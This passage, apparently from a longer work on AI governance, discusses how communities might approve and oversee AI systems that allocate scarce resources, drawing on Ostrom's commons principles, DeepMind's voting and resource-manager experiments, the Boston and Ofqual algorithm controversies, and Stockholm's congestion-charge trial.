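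Some protest will always happen outside official channels. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. A city could reasonably remove the cones and still learn from the protest that its approval process had not persuaded everyone.

Contestation is also unfair, because people with money and time organise more easily. Constant challenges could paralyse a coordinator that has to act every evening. A street could reduce that problem by letting residents contest the controller's goals, its measure of discomfort and its general rules at any time, while the limits already set for that evening stay in force.

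## Sharing the burden: AI systems that allocate scarce resources

A household may accept that the power line needs a controller and still reject the limit it receives. Someone who would accept a 3 kW limit for everybody may refuse 2.4 kW if a neighbor gets 3.6 kW. People who share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals have long had the same dispute, and some have settled it well enough to sustain the resource for generations.

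### Ostrom's principles

A fishery and a power line are both common-pool resources, meaning shared stocks from which each person's use leaves less for the others. In 1990 Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that characterise lasting institutions for managing such resources. Applied to the hundred households, they would look roughly like this:

| Principle | On the power line |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which homes share the line |
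| Benefits in proportion to costs, with rules that suit local conditions | A household that gives up more power gets something back |
| Users help to make the rules | Residents can change how the controller shares out power |
| Monitors answer to the users | An engineer whom the residents can dismiss checks the meters |
| Graduated sanctions | A household gets a warning before it loses its oven |
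| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A neighbour can hear a complaint the same week |
| Outside authorities let users organise | The city does not overrule the residents' association |
| Larger systems have several layers | Each street sets its own rules within a limit for the district |

Under the third principle in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, "most individuals affected" by the rules belong to the group that can modify them, which is more than a consultation offers. The fifth principle matches the penalty to the seriousness and context of the offence. A controller that switches off an oven at the first excess kilowatt does not do this, because it punishes someone who forgot the kettle was on as severely as someone who steals electricity every night. Ostrom thought a mild first penalty could be enough, because it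 shows the offender that somebody noticed and everyone else that the rule is working.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that bear on the principles and found good support for them, but also proposed rewording them. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) adds evidence from laboratory experiments, where people who could talk to each other took less from the shared stock and earned more together, even though nothing bound them to what they said. Her lecture also draws on large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the assumption that governments always look after resources better than users do.

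Most of this evidence concerns groups far smaller than the customers of a national grid, and it doesn't show what happens when users are strangers who cannot meet. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied that situation in the laboratory, with an AI allocating the shared resource.

### An AI scheme trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) asked whether an AI could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. In their game, four players receive coins at the start of each round. One player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a joint fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a "referee" divides it among the players.

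The researchers compared the AI's scheme with three rules that people had designed. The "strict egalitarian" rule gives everyone an equal share. The "libertarian" rule returns each player's contribution with its growth. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything earns as large a share as a rich player who does the same.

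Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes all of them, while the others have 4 each and contribute 2. The 16 coins in the fund grow to 25.6. Counting what they kept, the players finish the round with:

| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Libertarian | 16.0 | 5.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10.2 | 7.1 |

If the rich player had contributed nothing, they would have finished with 12.4 coins under the first rule and 10 under the third. The rich player therefore loses by contributing under the first rule and gains very little under the third. Real players largely followed these incentives. Contributions fell over time under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not.

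The AI had to find something better, and its training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected about 4,000 sets of data from people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. They made these simulated players vote between schemes, mostly for whichever paid them more relative to the coins they started with.
3. An AI adjusted its own scheme by trial and error to win as many simulated votes as possible.
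4. New people played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The chance of getting a scheme equalled its share of the group's four votes, which left no reason to vote tactically.
5. The researchers added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process.

The resulting scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won a majority against all three rivals. Koster and Balaguer (2023), in *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms*, reprint the paper with charts that separate the rich player's votes from the others', which gives these shares for the AI's scheme:

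| Rival | All votes | Rich player, unequal games | Poorer players, unequal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 61% | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 56% | 50% |

(For the libertarian rule, the votes in the charts add up to 24 fewer than the total in the text, so that row is approximate.)

Every group had three poorer players and one rich one, so a scheme could win by pleasing the three. That is mostly how the first AI's scheme beat the libertarian rule. A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, learned to pay mainly the poorer three. But this failed with real people, because the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. Of 736 participants, 57 percent preferred the first AI's scheme.

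The rich player had some protection because the others needed those 10 coins. On the street, the 25 households that a majority might single out have no leverage except refusing to comply, although 11 cheats are enough to trip the line. A controller that can switch off ovens removes that leverage too. A scheme trained to win votes there could put the burden on a minority without losing anything, unless the legislature had set limits. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective.

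The AI also did better than human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62 percent preferred the AI, largely because the human referees gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had. With so little training, the referees were not a test of how the AI would compare with experts in public finance.

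Participants did not know which referee was an AI. The researchers say that players might have preferred the humans if they had known, and that the results do not support "AI government". The votes also came from people who had already tried both schemes, at stakes of no more than £8. The results show that an AI can design rules that people like when they don't know an AI designed them. A legislature could use such a design as a proposal, but would still have to authorise it.

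### An AI manager for a shared pool

In the first game, a new supply of coins arrived every round. In a fishery, by contrast, overfishing this year leaves fewer fish next year. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a game with this feature and trained an AI to maximise the players' earnings rather than their votes.

Four players share a pool of 200 units, which the game presents as a field of flowers run by a "manager". In each round the manager offers some of the pool to each player. Players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which then grows by 40 percent. The pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it reaches zero. The pool can last indefinitely if everyone keeps no more than 29 percent of each offer, since the other 71 percent grows back to the original amount. But each player earns more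 in the short run by keeping more.

The researchers described the simplest managers with one formula. If the pool holds *R* units, a player who returned *c* in the last round, when all four together returned *C*, receives

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*.

When *w* is 1, everyone gets an equal share. When *w* is 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned. Values in between mix the two.

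Say the manager opens by offering 50 units to each player. Three of them return 40 and the fourth, call him Dan, returns nothing. The 120 units grow to 168, and the next offers are:

| Manager | Each of the three | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 42 | 42 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 49 | 21 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 56 | 0 |

Under the equal manager, Dan has taken 50 units and suffers no more than his neighbours do. If the others copy him, the pool will soon be empty. The proportional manager stops him, but it goes too far by excluding him permanently for one selfish choice. He has nothing to return in this round, so he receives nothing in the next.

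In the first experiment, 160 groups played up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of these managers and 40 under the AI.

| Manager | Games with at least one player active at the end | Games with all four active | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

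The Gini coefficient is zero when everyone earns the same. It was low under the equal and mixed managers because everyone earned little. Players under the AI manager earned about 150 percent more than those under the proportional manager, the best of the other three, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues write that all four players were active in 55 percent of the AI games that lasted, which would be 36 percent of all its games. But the 55 percent may refer to all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22, while 55 percent of the 26 games that lasted isn't a whole number.

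*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same results with two differences. It prints the growth factor as 1.4 in a formula that already adds 1, which would make returned units grow by 140 percent. The published version corrects this to 0.4. The published abstract also replaces "roughly equal gains" for players with a "more equal surplus", which is the accurate description because the Gini coefficient is above 0.2.

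The AI shared more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when it ran low. It often cut off players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer to draw them back. This partly resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, since players who lapsed lost only a few rounds of income and stayed in the game.

But unlike the residents of a street, the players could not talk, vote on the rules or choose the manager. The researchers left these things out deliberately to find out whether sharing managed from above could work without them. It could, but they did not compare the AI with a group that was free to organise itself, so residents who held a meeting might do as well as the AI.

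### The simpler scheme that players preferred

The AI's policy was hard to explain, even for the people who built it. They therefore studied what it did and wrote a simple imitation, using the same formula but letting *w* depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The large exponent keeps *w* close to zero until the pool is nearly full. With 168 units left, *w* is about 0.02 and Dan receives less than one unit. If the other three now return 45 each, the pool grows to 189, *w* rises to 0.29, and Dan receives about 14, which gives him another chance after losing one round. The researchers could explain to players in a few sentences that the manager tends to give some flowers to everyone when there are plenty, and favours those who returned the most when there are few.

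In the second experiment, the simple scheme earned players about as much as the AI did and shared the money more equally. The researchers then retrained the AI on a much larger set of games. In the third experiment, with 80 groups under each manager, the new AI earned its players more than the simple scheme did but still shared the money less equally.

Players nevertheless clearly preferred the simple scheme. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. This may be the study's most important result for AI coordinators, because an engineer who looked only at total earnings would have chosen the AI and left people less content.

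The reason for the preference is less certain. The researchers told one group of players how the simple scheme worked, but told the other only that its manager aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. Players under the simple scheme may have liked its rule, being told a rule at all, or the more equal results. Each group also rated only the manager it had played under, so no player compared the two. To separate these causes, researchers would have to explain both schemes equally well, which is difficult when one of them has no short explanation.

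Familiarity might also narrow the gap. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and earnings under the AI rose from the first to the third while those under the proportional manager fell. People may come to trust a manager they don't understand once they have seen good results from it. But each unit was worth less than a penny, the whole session took at most about 35 minutes, and nobody knew that the "manager" was an AI. All the participants lived in the UK or the United States. The study doesn't show whether a household that loses its heating would demand reasons more insistently than someone who loses a few flowers in a game, or would care more about results.

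If the preference is real, it may make sense for an AI to search for a good way to share the burden, for people to turn what it finds into a rule short enough to print, and for a legislature to vote on that rule. For the power line, the rule could be that everyone gets an equal limit while the line has capacity to spare, and that on evenings when capacity is short, households that cut back the day before get a higher limit. This would probably waste some power compared with the best possible controller, but households could work out for themselves why their limits were low, and residents would have voted for a rule they could read.

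### From games to real economies

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that trains neural networks to design auctions, taxes and rules for sharing, and acknowledges that the field is far from practical use. In one project, an AI set taxes for simulated workers who gathered wood and stone and built houses. Its objective was to maximize output multiplied by equality. It chose marginal tax rates above 50 percent for everyone and up to 80 percent for those on lower incomes, which Tacchetti and colleagues think few governments or voters would accept. The policy was good for the simulated workers, but they differed from real people in ways the designers had not captured.

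Real people also learn to game a system. The controller described earlier measures how much each household minds losing power, and cuts 1.6 kW from the 25 households that mind least and 0.8 kW from the other 75. If it relies on what households report, one of the 25 can roughly halve its cut by claiming to mind as much as the others. If all 25 do this, the controller can no longer distinguish between households and cuts 1 kW from each, which returns the street to the quarter cut. The households that really do mind more are then worse off than if everyone had been honest.

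Economists have known for decades how to discourage this in simple cases. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that schemes designed by machine learning carry no such guarantee, and that people who know their behaviour will train the system may try to steer it. They say that AI-designed schemes are not ready for real-world use, especially in sensitive matters such as sharing wealth or protecting public health. They also point out that public policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, and that large neural networks are weakest at transparency.

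Two public bodies have used algorithms to divide a scarce resource among people who had much more at stake than a few pounds. Both used older kinds of software rather than neural networks, and both gave up within weeks.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools were spending more than $100 million a year on transport. In 2017 the district held a competition for better ways to plan its bus routes, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Their software allowed the district to run about 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year.

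One bus can serve several schools each morning if they start at different times, so start times largely determine how many buses the district needs. The researchers extended their method to choose the start times too. The district wanted teenagers to start later because doctors had linked early starts to poor sleep and health. It also wanted to get young children home before late afternoon and to save money.

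In early December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy that set out these priorities. Within days the district published the schedule the software had produced. More than four-fifths of schools would change their hours. The share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. Many primary schools would start at around 7:15 and send children home in the early afternoon, to free buses for the later high school starts.

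Parents packed meetings and signed petitions. A parent with a fixed shift now had to find and pay for several hours of childcare every afternoon. The superintendent withdrew the schedule on 22 December, about two weeks after publishing it.

The software had worked well by the standards the district gave it. The MIT researchers also found that their schedule would have spread the convenient start times more evenly between racial groups than the old one, which had favoured white students. Withdrawing the plan therefore protected some families but harmed others who had been badly served for years and had perhaps complained less loudly. Part of the problem was the software's goal, which gave too little weight to how much each family's day would change. Treating a two-hour shift as much worse than two one-hour shifts would have produced a less disruptive schedule, though probably a more expensive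 one.

The approval process made this worse. The school committee had the legal power to act, but it voted for priorities before families had seen what those priorities meant for their school. Almost anyone can support healthier hours for teenagers. A vote on the schedule itself, after a month of public comment, would have revealed the childcare problem while the district could still adjust the plan.

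### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Universities still needed A-level grades to decide which 18-year-olds to admit. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. That made good grades scarce, since a top grade for one student left fewer for everyone else. Ofqual's method for A-levels had three main steps:

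1. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked all their students in each subject.
2. A statistical model worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in each subject. It used the school's results from recent years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams.
3. The model handed out those grades in the teachers' order. Teachers' predictions counted only where a school had few students in the subject.

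Imagine a school where 20 students take chemistry and the model allows it two As, no A*, and one fail. The best chemist in the school cannot get an A*, however good she is. The student ranked last fails, even if the teacher was confident that all 20 would pass.

Students received their results on 13 August. Nearly 40 percent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Private schools gained more than state schools, partly because they had more small classes, where teachers' optimistic predictions stood. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government abandoned the method and gave students whichever was higher, the teacher's prediction or the model's grade. Scotland had dropped a similar method a week earlier.

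The model had done what the minister asked, although the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". It kept overall results close to those of earlier years, whereas the teachers' predictions raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to more than a third. Better statistics might have reduced the flaw in how the method treated small classes. The main problem would have remained, because nobody had sat the exams and no model could have identified the students who would have beaten expectations. The government had chosen fairness between one year and the next over judging each student on their own work, and the students who lost out had done nothing to deserve it.

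Ofqual had authorisation in the ordinary sense. It was a statutory regulator acting on a minister's direction, and it had consulted the public in April, received more than 12,000 responses and found broad support for its approach. As in Boston, people had approved a general aim before they knew what they would each receive. This is a serious problem for any AI coordinator that seeks approval in advance. The public would have learned much more from a trial run on the previous year's students than from a description of the method. The trial could have shown how many students would have received the wrong grade and at which kinds of school.

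University places were still scarce after the model was dropped. Many more students now had the grades universities had asked for, and popular courses did not have room for them all. The government had to lift its limits on student numbers, including for medicine, and some students had to wait a year for their place.

### A trial in American health care

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, has begun a trial that raises some of the same issues. In June 2025 the agency that runs it announced that private companies would use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in six states from January 2026. Medicare had paid for most of these treatments without requiring advance approval. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare by preventing unnecessary care.

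Members of Congress and doctors' groups objected before the trial started. The agency replied that a qualified clinician, not the software, would make every decision to refuse payment, and that the trial covered treatments prone to waste or fraud. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the company's financial incentive. Boston's planners and Ofqual had nothing to gain from any particular family's loss, whereas a company that receives a share of the savings earns more when it approves less. A patient who is refused has to wonder whether the clinician would still have agreed with the software if the company earned just as much from an approval.

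## Trying a restriction before voting on it: congestion charges

Boston's families and England's students found out what a policy meant for them only after someone had approved it. A government can instead impose a restriction for a few months and then let people vote on it. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the inner city at busy times. Among people with an opinion, the share who said they would vote for the charge rose from about a third just before it began to more than two-thirds five years later.

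### Why a majority can reject what it would later keep

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how voters can reject a reform that most of them would want to keep once they had it. Voters can do this without being irrational or afraid of risk. They know how many people will gain, but some don't know whether they will be among the gainers.

Take a town of 100 voters and a toll that would leave 60 of them better off by one point and 40 worse off by one point. Of the 60 gainers, 49 already know that they will gain, perhaps because they travel by bus. The other 51 voters drive, and cannot tell whether a faster journey will be worth the toll to them. They consist of 11 gainers and 40 losers, so each of them can expect on average

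(11 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 51 = −29/51 ≈ −0.57.

All 51 vote no, and the toll fails 51 to 49. If the town had introduced it anyway, 11 of the 51 would have found that they gained, and the town would have voted 60 to 40 to keep it.

Voting again next year would not help, because people can't learn how a toll affects them if it was never introduced. Voters can more easily correct the opposite mistake of adopting a reform that harms most of them. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled to 100 voters, 10 people know they will gain 0.3 points. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everybody votes yes. The 70 then find out that they have lost, and can vote to repeal the reform. Over time, this difference between the two mistakes favours the status quo.

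The gainers could try to win over the uncertain voters by promising compensation. If each of the 60 gainers promised to pay 0.7 points, the total of 42 would give each of the 40 losers 1.05, and everyone would be better off. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that such promises may not last, because once the toll exists, the 60 are a majority and can vote to stop paying.

In *A political economy model of road pricing*, De Borger and Proost applied the same reasoning to tolls and found that a majority against a toll will also be against trying it. The 51 can foresee that the town will vote 60 to 40 to keep the toll after a trial, and on average they expect to lose from that. De Borger and Proost conclude that politicians who want a toll may have to start the trial without asking voters first, which is roughly what happened in Stockholm.

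### Stockholm's seven months

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a trial of congestion charges in return. In a City of Stockholm council document, opposition councillors complained that 78 percent of residents had voted for parties that said no to the charge. A referendum came only after the trial. Opponents had called for one because they were confident of winning it, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson 2014).

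Stockholm's trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Equipment at 18 points around the inner city identified each vehicle, and drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about $1.50 to $3) per crossing on weekdays, depending on the hour, up to 60 kronor a day. The city had hoped to cut traffic by 10 to 15 percent, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* (Hårsman and Quigley, 2011) reports that about 22 percent fewer vehicles crossed the boundary, and Eliasson puts the reduction in congestion at 30 to 50 percent.

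Stockholm voted on 17 September. The minutes of Stockholm City Council record 51.3 percent for the charge and 45.5 percent against. Excluding blank votes gives the commonly reported 53 percent in favour. The charge had been off for seven weeks by then, so voters had recently seen the city both with and without it. On the same day, they gave a majority to the parties that had opposed the charge. Those parties had promised to respect the referendum, and the charge returned in August 2007.

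Only the vote in the City of Stockholm counted. Fourteen of the 25 other municipalities in Greater Stockholm held their own votes, in which about 40 percent of voters supported making the charge permanent. Nobody knows how the whole region would have voted. The charge lost if all the votes are added together, but that total is misleading because the only municipalities outside the city that held votes had centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge.

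In another City of Stockholm document, opposition councillors objected that the suburbs were clearly affected and had no influence. This resembles the complaint that Euclid's voters made zoning rules that also burdened people outside the town. In Stockholm, residents inside the boundary bore costs too, though accounts differ on how their costs compared with those of people outside. Eliasson writes that residents inside paid much more on average and saved less time. Hårsman and Quigley describe the insiders' costs as lower, since anyone who lived and worked in the centre could commute without paying.

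Sources also give different figures for support before the trial, mainly because their surveys covered different areas and used different questions. These sources include *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) and *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson).

| Source | What the poll asked | Area | 2004 | Just before the trial | During the trial |
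|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasson | How would you vote in a referendum? (without "don't know") | County | 43% | 34% | 53% |
| Börjesson | How would you vote in a referendum? | City | over 45% | under 40% | not given |
| Börjesson and colleagues | Would you vote for permanent charges? | City | 40% | 36% | 52% |
| Hårsman and Quigley | Do you support the experiment? | Region | not given | not given | 54% |

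The figures are more consistent than they look. Eliasson found support about three points higher in the city than in the county, which accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows. Supporting an experiment is also a smaller commitment than voting for a permanent charge. In every poll that covered the months before the trial, support fell as the trial approached, then reached a small majority, or close to one, once drivers were paying.

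Support then kept rising. 65 percent answered yes to Eliasson's question in 2007 and 68 percent in 2011, and Börjesson puts support in the city above 70 percent by 2013. In January 2016 the government raised the peak charge by 75 percent and began charging on a motorway that had been the only free route between the north and south of the city. Support for the charges fell to 60 percent, the first drop since they began. But support for charging on the motorway rose from 47 to 53 percent after drivers began paying there.

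### Edinburgh, Gothenburg and New York

In February 2005, Edinburgh held a vote on a proposed congestion charge of £2 a day without trying it first. About three-quarters of those who voted rejected the charge, and the city dropped it. Transport & Environment attributes the different result in Stockholm to the fact that Stockholm voted after a trial. That may be right, since polls in Stockholm just before the trial suggested the charge would clearly lose. But the two cities also had different roads, public transport and charging plans, and nobody knows what effect Edinburgh's charge would have had.

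Gothenburg started charging drivers in January 2013 and held its vote in September 2014. Support was only 27 percent just before the charge began and rose afterwards, but 55 percent still voted to abolish it. Börjesson reports that most Gothenburg residents lost more from the charge than they gained. The city had less congestion than Stockholm to begin with, and only about a quarter of peak journeys across the boundary were by public transport, compared with about three-quarters in Stockholm. Experience doesn't always win people over elsewhere either, as several American cities have voted out traffic cameras after living with them.

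Gothenburg kept its congestion charge after residents voted to abolish it, although it looks like Fernandez and Rodrik's case of a reform that voters should be able to correct by repeal. The vote was advisory, and politicians kept the charge because its revenue was paying for a large infrastructure package. The biggest project was a railway link whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. In January 2015, four months after the vote, the charge's peak rate rose by 22 percent. A poll soon after the vote found 51 percent in favour of the charge, but it asked about the charge as part of the financing for the package.

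New York did not hold a referendum on its congestion charge. A 2019 state law authorised a toll for driving into Manhattan south of 60th Street. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start, and revived it after that November's elections at $9 instead of $15 for most cars at busy times. The toll began on 5 January 2025. The transit authority, which runs the toll, reported about 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a drop of about 11 percent.

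Siena College polled New Yorkers before and after the start:

| | For the toll (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| City voters, December 2024 | 32 | 56 |
| City voters, March 2025 | 42 | 35 |
| State voters, December 2024 | 29 | 51 |
| State voters, March 2025 | 33 | 40 |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the first poll asked whether people supported the plan, and the second asked whether the toll should stay or go. By March, President Trump was also trying to end the toll and Hochul was defending it, so some of the change in a mostly Democratic city may reflect party loyalty. Even so, city voters had moved from clear opposition to narrow support, while voters statewide still leaned against the toll.

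New Yorkers will elect a governor and a legislature on 3 November 2026, and Hochul's opponent, Bruce Blakeman, has opposed the toll. The result will be a poor measure of what voters think of the toll, because they will also be considering housing, taxes and much else. If Stockholm's 2006 election had not included a separate question on the congestion charge, the result would have looked like a defeat for the charge.

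### What changed people's minds

The simplest explanation for what happened in Stockholm is that the charge worked and people noticed. Self-interest also influenced the vote. Hårsman and Quigley compared results across voting districts and estimated that a 10 percent cut in commuting time raised support by about 2 percentage points, while a 10 percent rise in the extra cost of commuting lowered it by about 4 points. Districts that favoured the opposition parties were also much more likely to vote no, although some people may have chosen those parties because they opposed the charge.

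But differences between districts don't explain why opinion changed over time. Eliasson found that support rose in every group, including drivers who paid often, among whom it went from a low of 15 percent to 53 percent in 2011. Support more than tripled even among people who believed the charge had no effect on congestion. By 2010 and 2011, belief in the benefits had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support for the charge stayed high. If people were only finding out whether they gained or lost, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, support should have risen among those who gained and stayed low among those who lost. The model explains how a majority can reject a toll it would later keep, but it doesn't fully explain the change in Stockholm.

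Support may have grown because people resigned themselves to the charge. Transport & Environment describes a German survey which found that people view road pricing more favourably once they think they cannot avoid it. Resignation is a weak explanation for the first jump in support, because in the spring of 2006 the charge was temporary and voters would soon be able to end it. It better explains the rise from 53 to 65 percent, which came after the referendum had settled the matter.

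A related explanation is that people dislike losing what they have. Before the trial, a driver might care more about the new fee than about the promised time saving, but afterwards they might care more about losing the time saving than about no longer paying the fee. This would also explain why support dipped when the government revised the charge in 2016, and why support for the new motorway charge then grew.

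Newspaper coverage also became much more favorable. The share of articles about the trial that were positive rose from 3 percent before it began to 42 percent during it, while the negative share fell from 39 to 22 percent. The coverage may have changed readers' minds, or journalists and readers may both have responded to the emptier roads. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because support kept rising after newspapers lost interest, and the drop in support in 2016 came with almost no coverage.

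How the revenue was spent probably affected public opinion less than economists had expected. Drivers received almost none of it during the trial, when opinion changed most. The later decision to spend it on a new bypass may have reassured them, and Eliasson thinks they also took it as a sign that driving was acceptable. He suggests that the charge became less of a moral issue once the vote gave it democratic legitimacy and every party accepted it. He admits that this is partly speculation. In Gothenburg, the revenue kept politicians committed to the charge but did not persuade most voters.

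People's later support is evidence that the charge was a good policy if they came to support it because they had learned about its benefits, but it is much weaker evidence if they would have grown attached to almost any arrangement that lasted long enough. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose unpopular policies on the grounds that voters will like them later, and worries that this would excuse all sorts of paternalism. The resident who secretly wired a controller into the street's supply could make the same argument. Stockholm's trial broke an election promise, but it was easier to justify because elected bodies authorised it, it ended on a fixed date, and voters could refuse to bring it back.

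### Trying out an AI coordinator

Stockholm's charge was easy to test because it was a fixed list of prices. Drivers voted in September on the same charge they had paid in the spring. If the hundred households tried their controller from January to July and then voted, a later update could still change who waits and for how long, so they might not get the controller they approved.

Suppose 60 households gain one point each from the controller and 40 lose one point each, and everyone knows that an update after the vote will unpredictably change which households gain and which lose. Each household then has a 60 percent chance of gaining and a 40 percent chance of losing, for an average gain of 0.2 points. All 100 could sensibly vote yes, including the 40 that will lose. They know from the trial how many households to expect in each group, but not which group they will be in. They would need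 another vote once the new limits had taken effect, and unlike Gothenburg's vote, it would have to be binding.

The association could instead promise to keep the method and its bounds unchanged for several years and run another trial before altering them. Börjesson advises cities to keep a charge's design and price level constant, since support declines after revisions. A controller could still vary its limits from evening to evening within the approved bounds. The drawback is that residents would have to wait for improvements to the method, including some that might make it fairer.

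A trial is also bad at revealing rare failures. Stockholm's lasted 210 days. Suppose the controller has a fault that cuts off the whole street on a random evening about once every three years, or with a probability of 1/1,095 a day. The chance that a trial of that length would miss it is

(1 − 1/1,095)²¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 96 percent. Even a trial with no failures proves little about safety. If failures happened once every 70 days on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no failures in a 210-day trial. Failures may also depend on conditions that the trial didn't include. A trial from January to July would include no autumn storms, and a summer trial would include no freezing evenings when every heater is on. Engineers could simulate such evenings, but residents would then be relying on the engineers' judgement rather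 than their own experience.

People may also behave differently during a trial. Fernandez and Rodrik show that it may not be worth paying to adapt to a reform that will soon end. A household is unlikely to buy a battery for a seven-month test, so the controller's limits might hurt more during the trial than later. But the controller's makers would have a strong reason to watch it unusually closely until the vote.

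Experience is an imperfect guide because people often don't notice how a restriction has changed their lives. Judging by their own accounts, Stockholm drivers didn't notice about three-quarters of the fall in their car trips. People also forgot their earlier opinions. In 2006, 29 percent said that they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13 percent said that they had become more positive in 2006. Voters therefore need measurements as well as their own memories. The official evaluation of Stockholm's trial produced almost 30 reports, according to Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014). On the street, most of the data would come from the controller itself, so the association would need separate meters and someone independent to read them.

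Switching off Stockholm's charge was simple, and traffic returned almost to its old level at once. Börjesson and colleagues found that traffic stayed 5 to 10 percent below that level over the following year, perhaps because some drivers had found alternatives they preferred. It would be harder to go back on a street that had come to depend on its controller during the trial, so the association should keep the old equipment working until after the vote.

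## Mutual compliance and enforcement: traffic law and automated cameras

A trial can show people what a restriction achieves only if most of them follow it. On the street with the overloaded power line, there will be a blackout if 11 of the hundred households break the rule, so even a household that likes the rule has reason to wonder whether its neighbours are following it.

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of military conscription, the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that many people will accept a burdensome demand if they trust the government to keep its word and apply its rules fairly, and if they believe that others are doing their share. She calls this contingent consent. During the American Civil War, for example, a drafted man could escape service by paying $300, and poorer men resented this so much that Congress largely abolished the payment in 1864.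 Contingent consent is weaker than consent in the strict sense, since most people who give it never agreed to be bound and the state can punish them if they refuse.

Contingent consent explains why willing people may want enforcement. Suppose four of the hundred households will cheat whatever their neighbours do. Another four will comply only while fewer than four households cheat, and four more only while fewer than eight do. The other 88 always comply. When the first four cheat, the next four follow, then the last four, and with 12 households cheating the line trips. But if a fine deters just one of the original four, only three households cheat, and the eight that were willing to follow the rule go on complying.

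Enforcement can miss some violators, but it must not fine households that kept to their limit, because that would destroy their trust in whoever runs the scheme. Levi's evidence comes mostly from historical comparisons, which cannot cleanly separate people who comply because others do from people who comply because they fear punishment.

### How traffic law won acceptance

Before drivers could follow shared rules, Americans had to settle who could use the street. Custom had let people walk, trade and play in the roadway. *Fighting Traffic* (2008), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how this changed in the 1920s, when motor vehicles killed more than 200,000 people in the United States. Many city residents blamed the cars. In Cincinnati in 1923, about 42,000 people signed a petition for an ordinance requiring every car to have a mechanical governor limiting it to 25 miles per hour. Car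 dealers and motor clubs campaigned hard against the ordinance, and voters rejected it.

Motoring groups promoted restrictions on pedestrians instead. "Jay" was slang for an ignorant person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and their allies spread the term through school safety lessons and publicity campaigns, and Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. Los Angeles restricted pedestrian crossing in 1925. The Department of Commerce, which had produced the model zoning act, later backed a similar model traffic ordinance.

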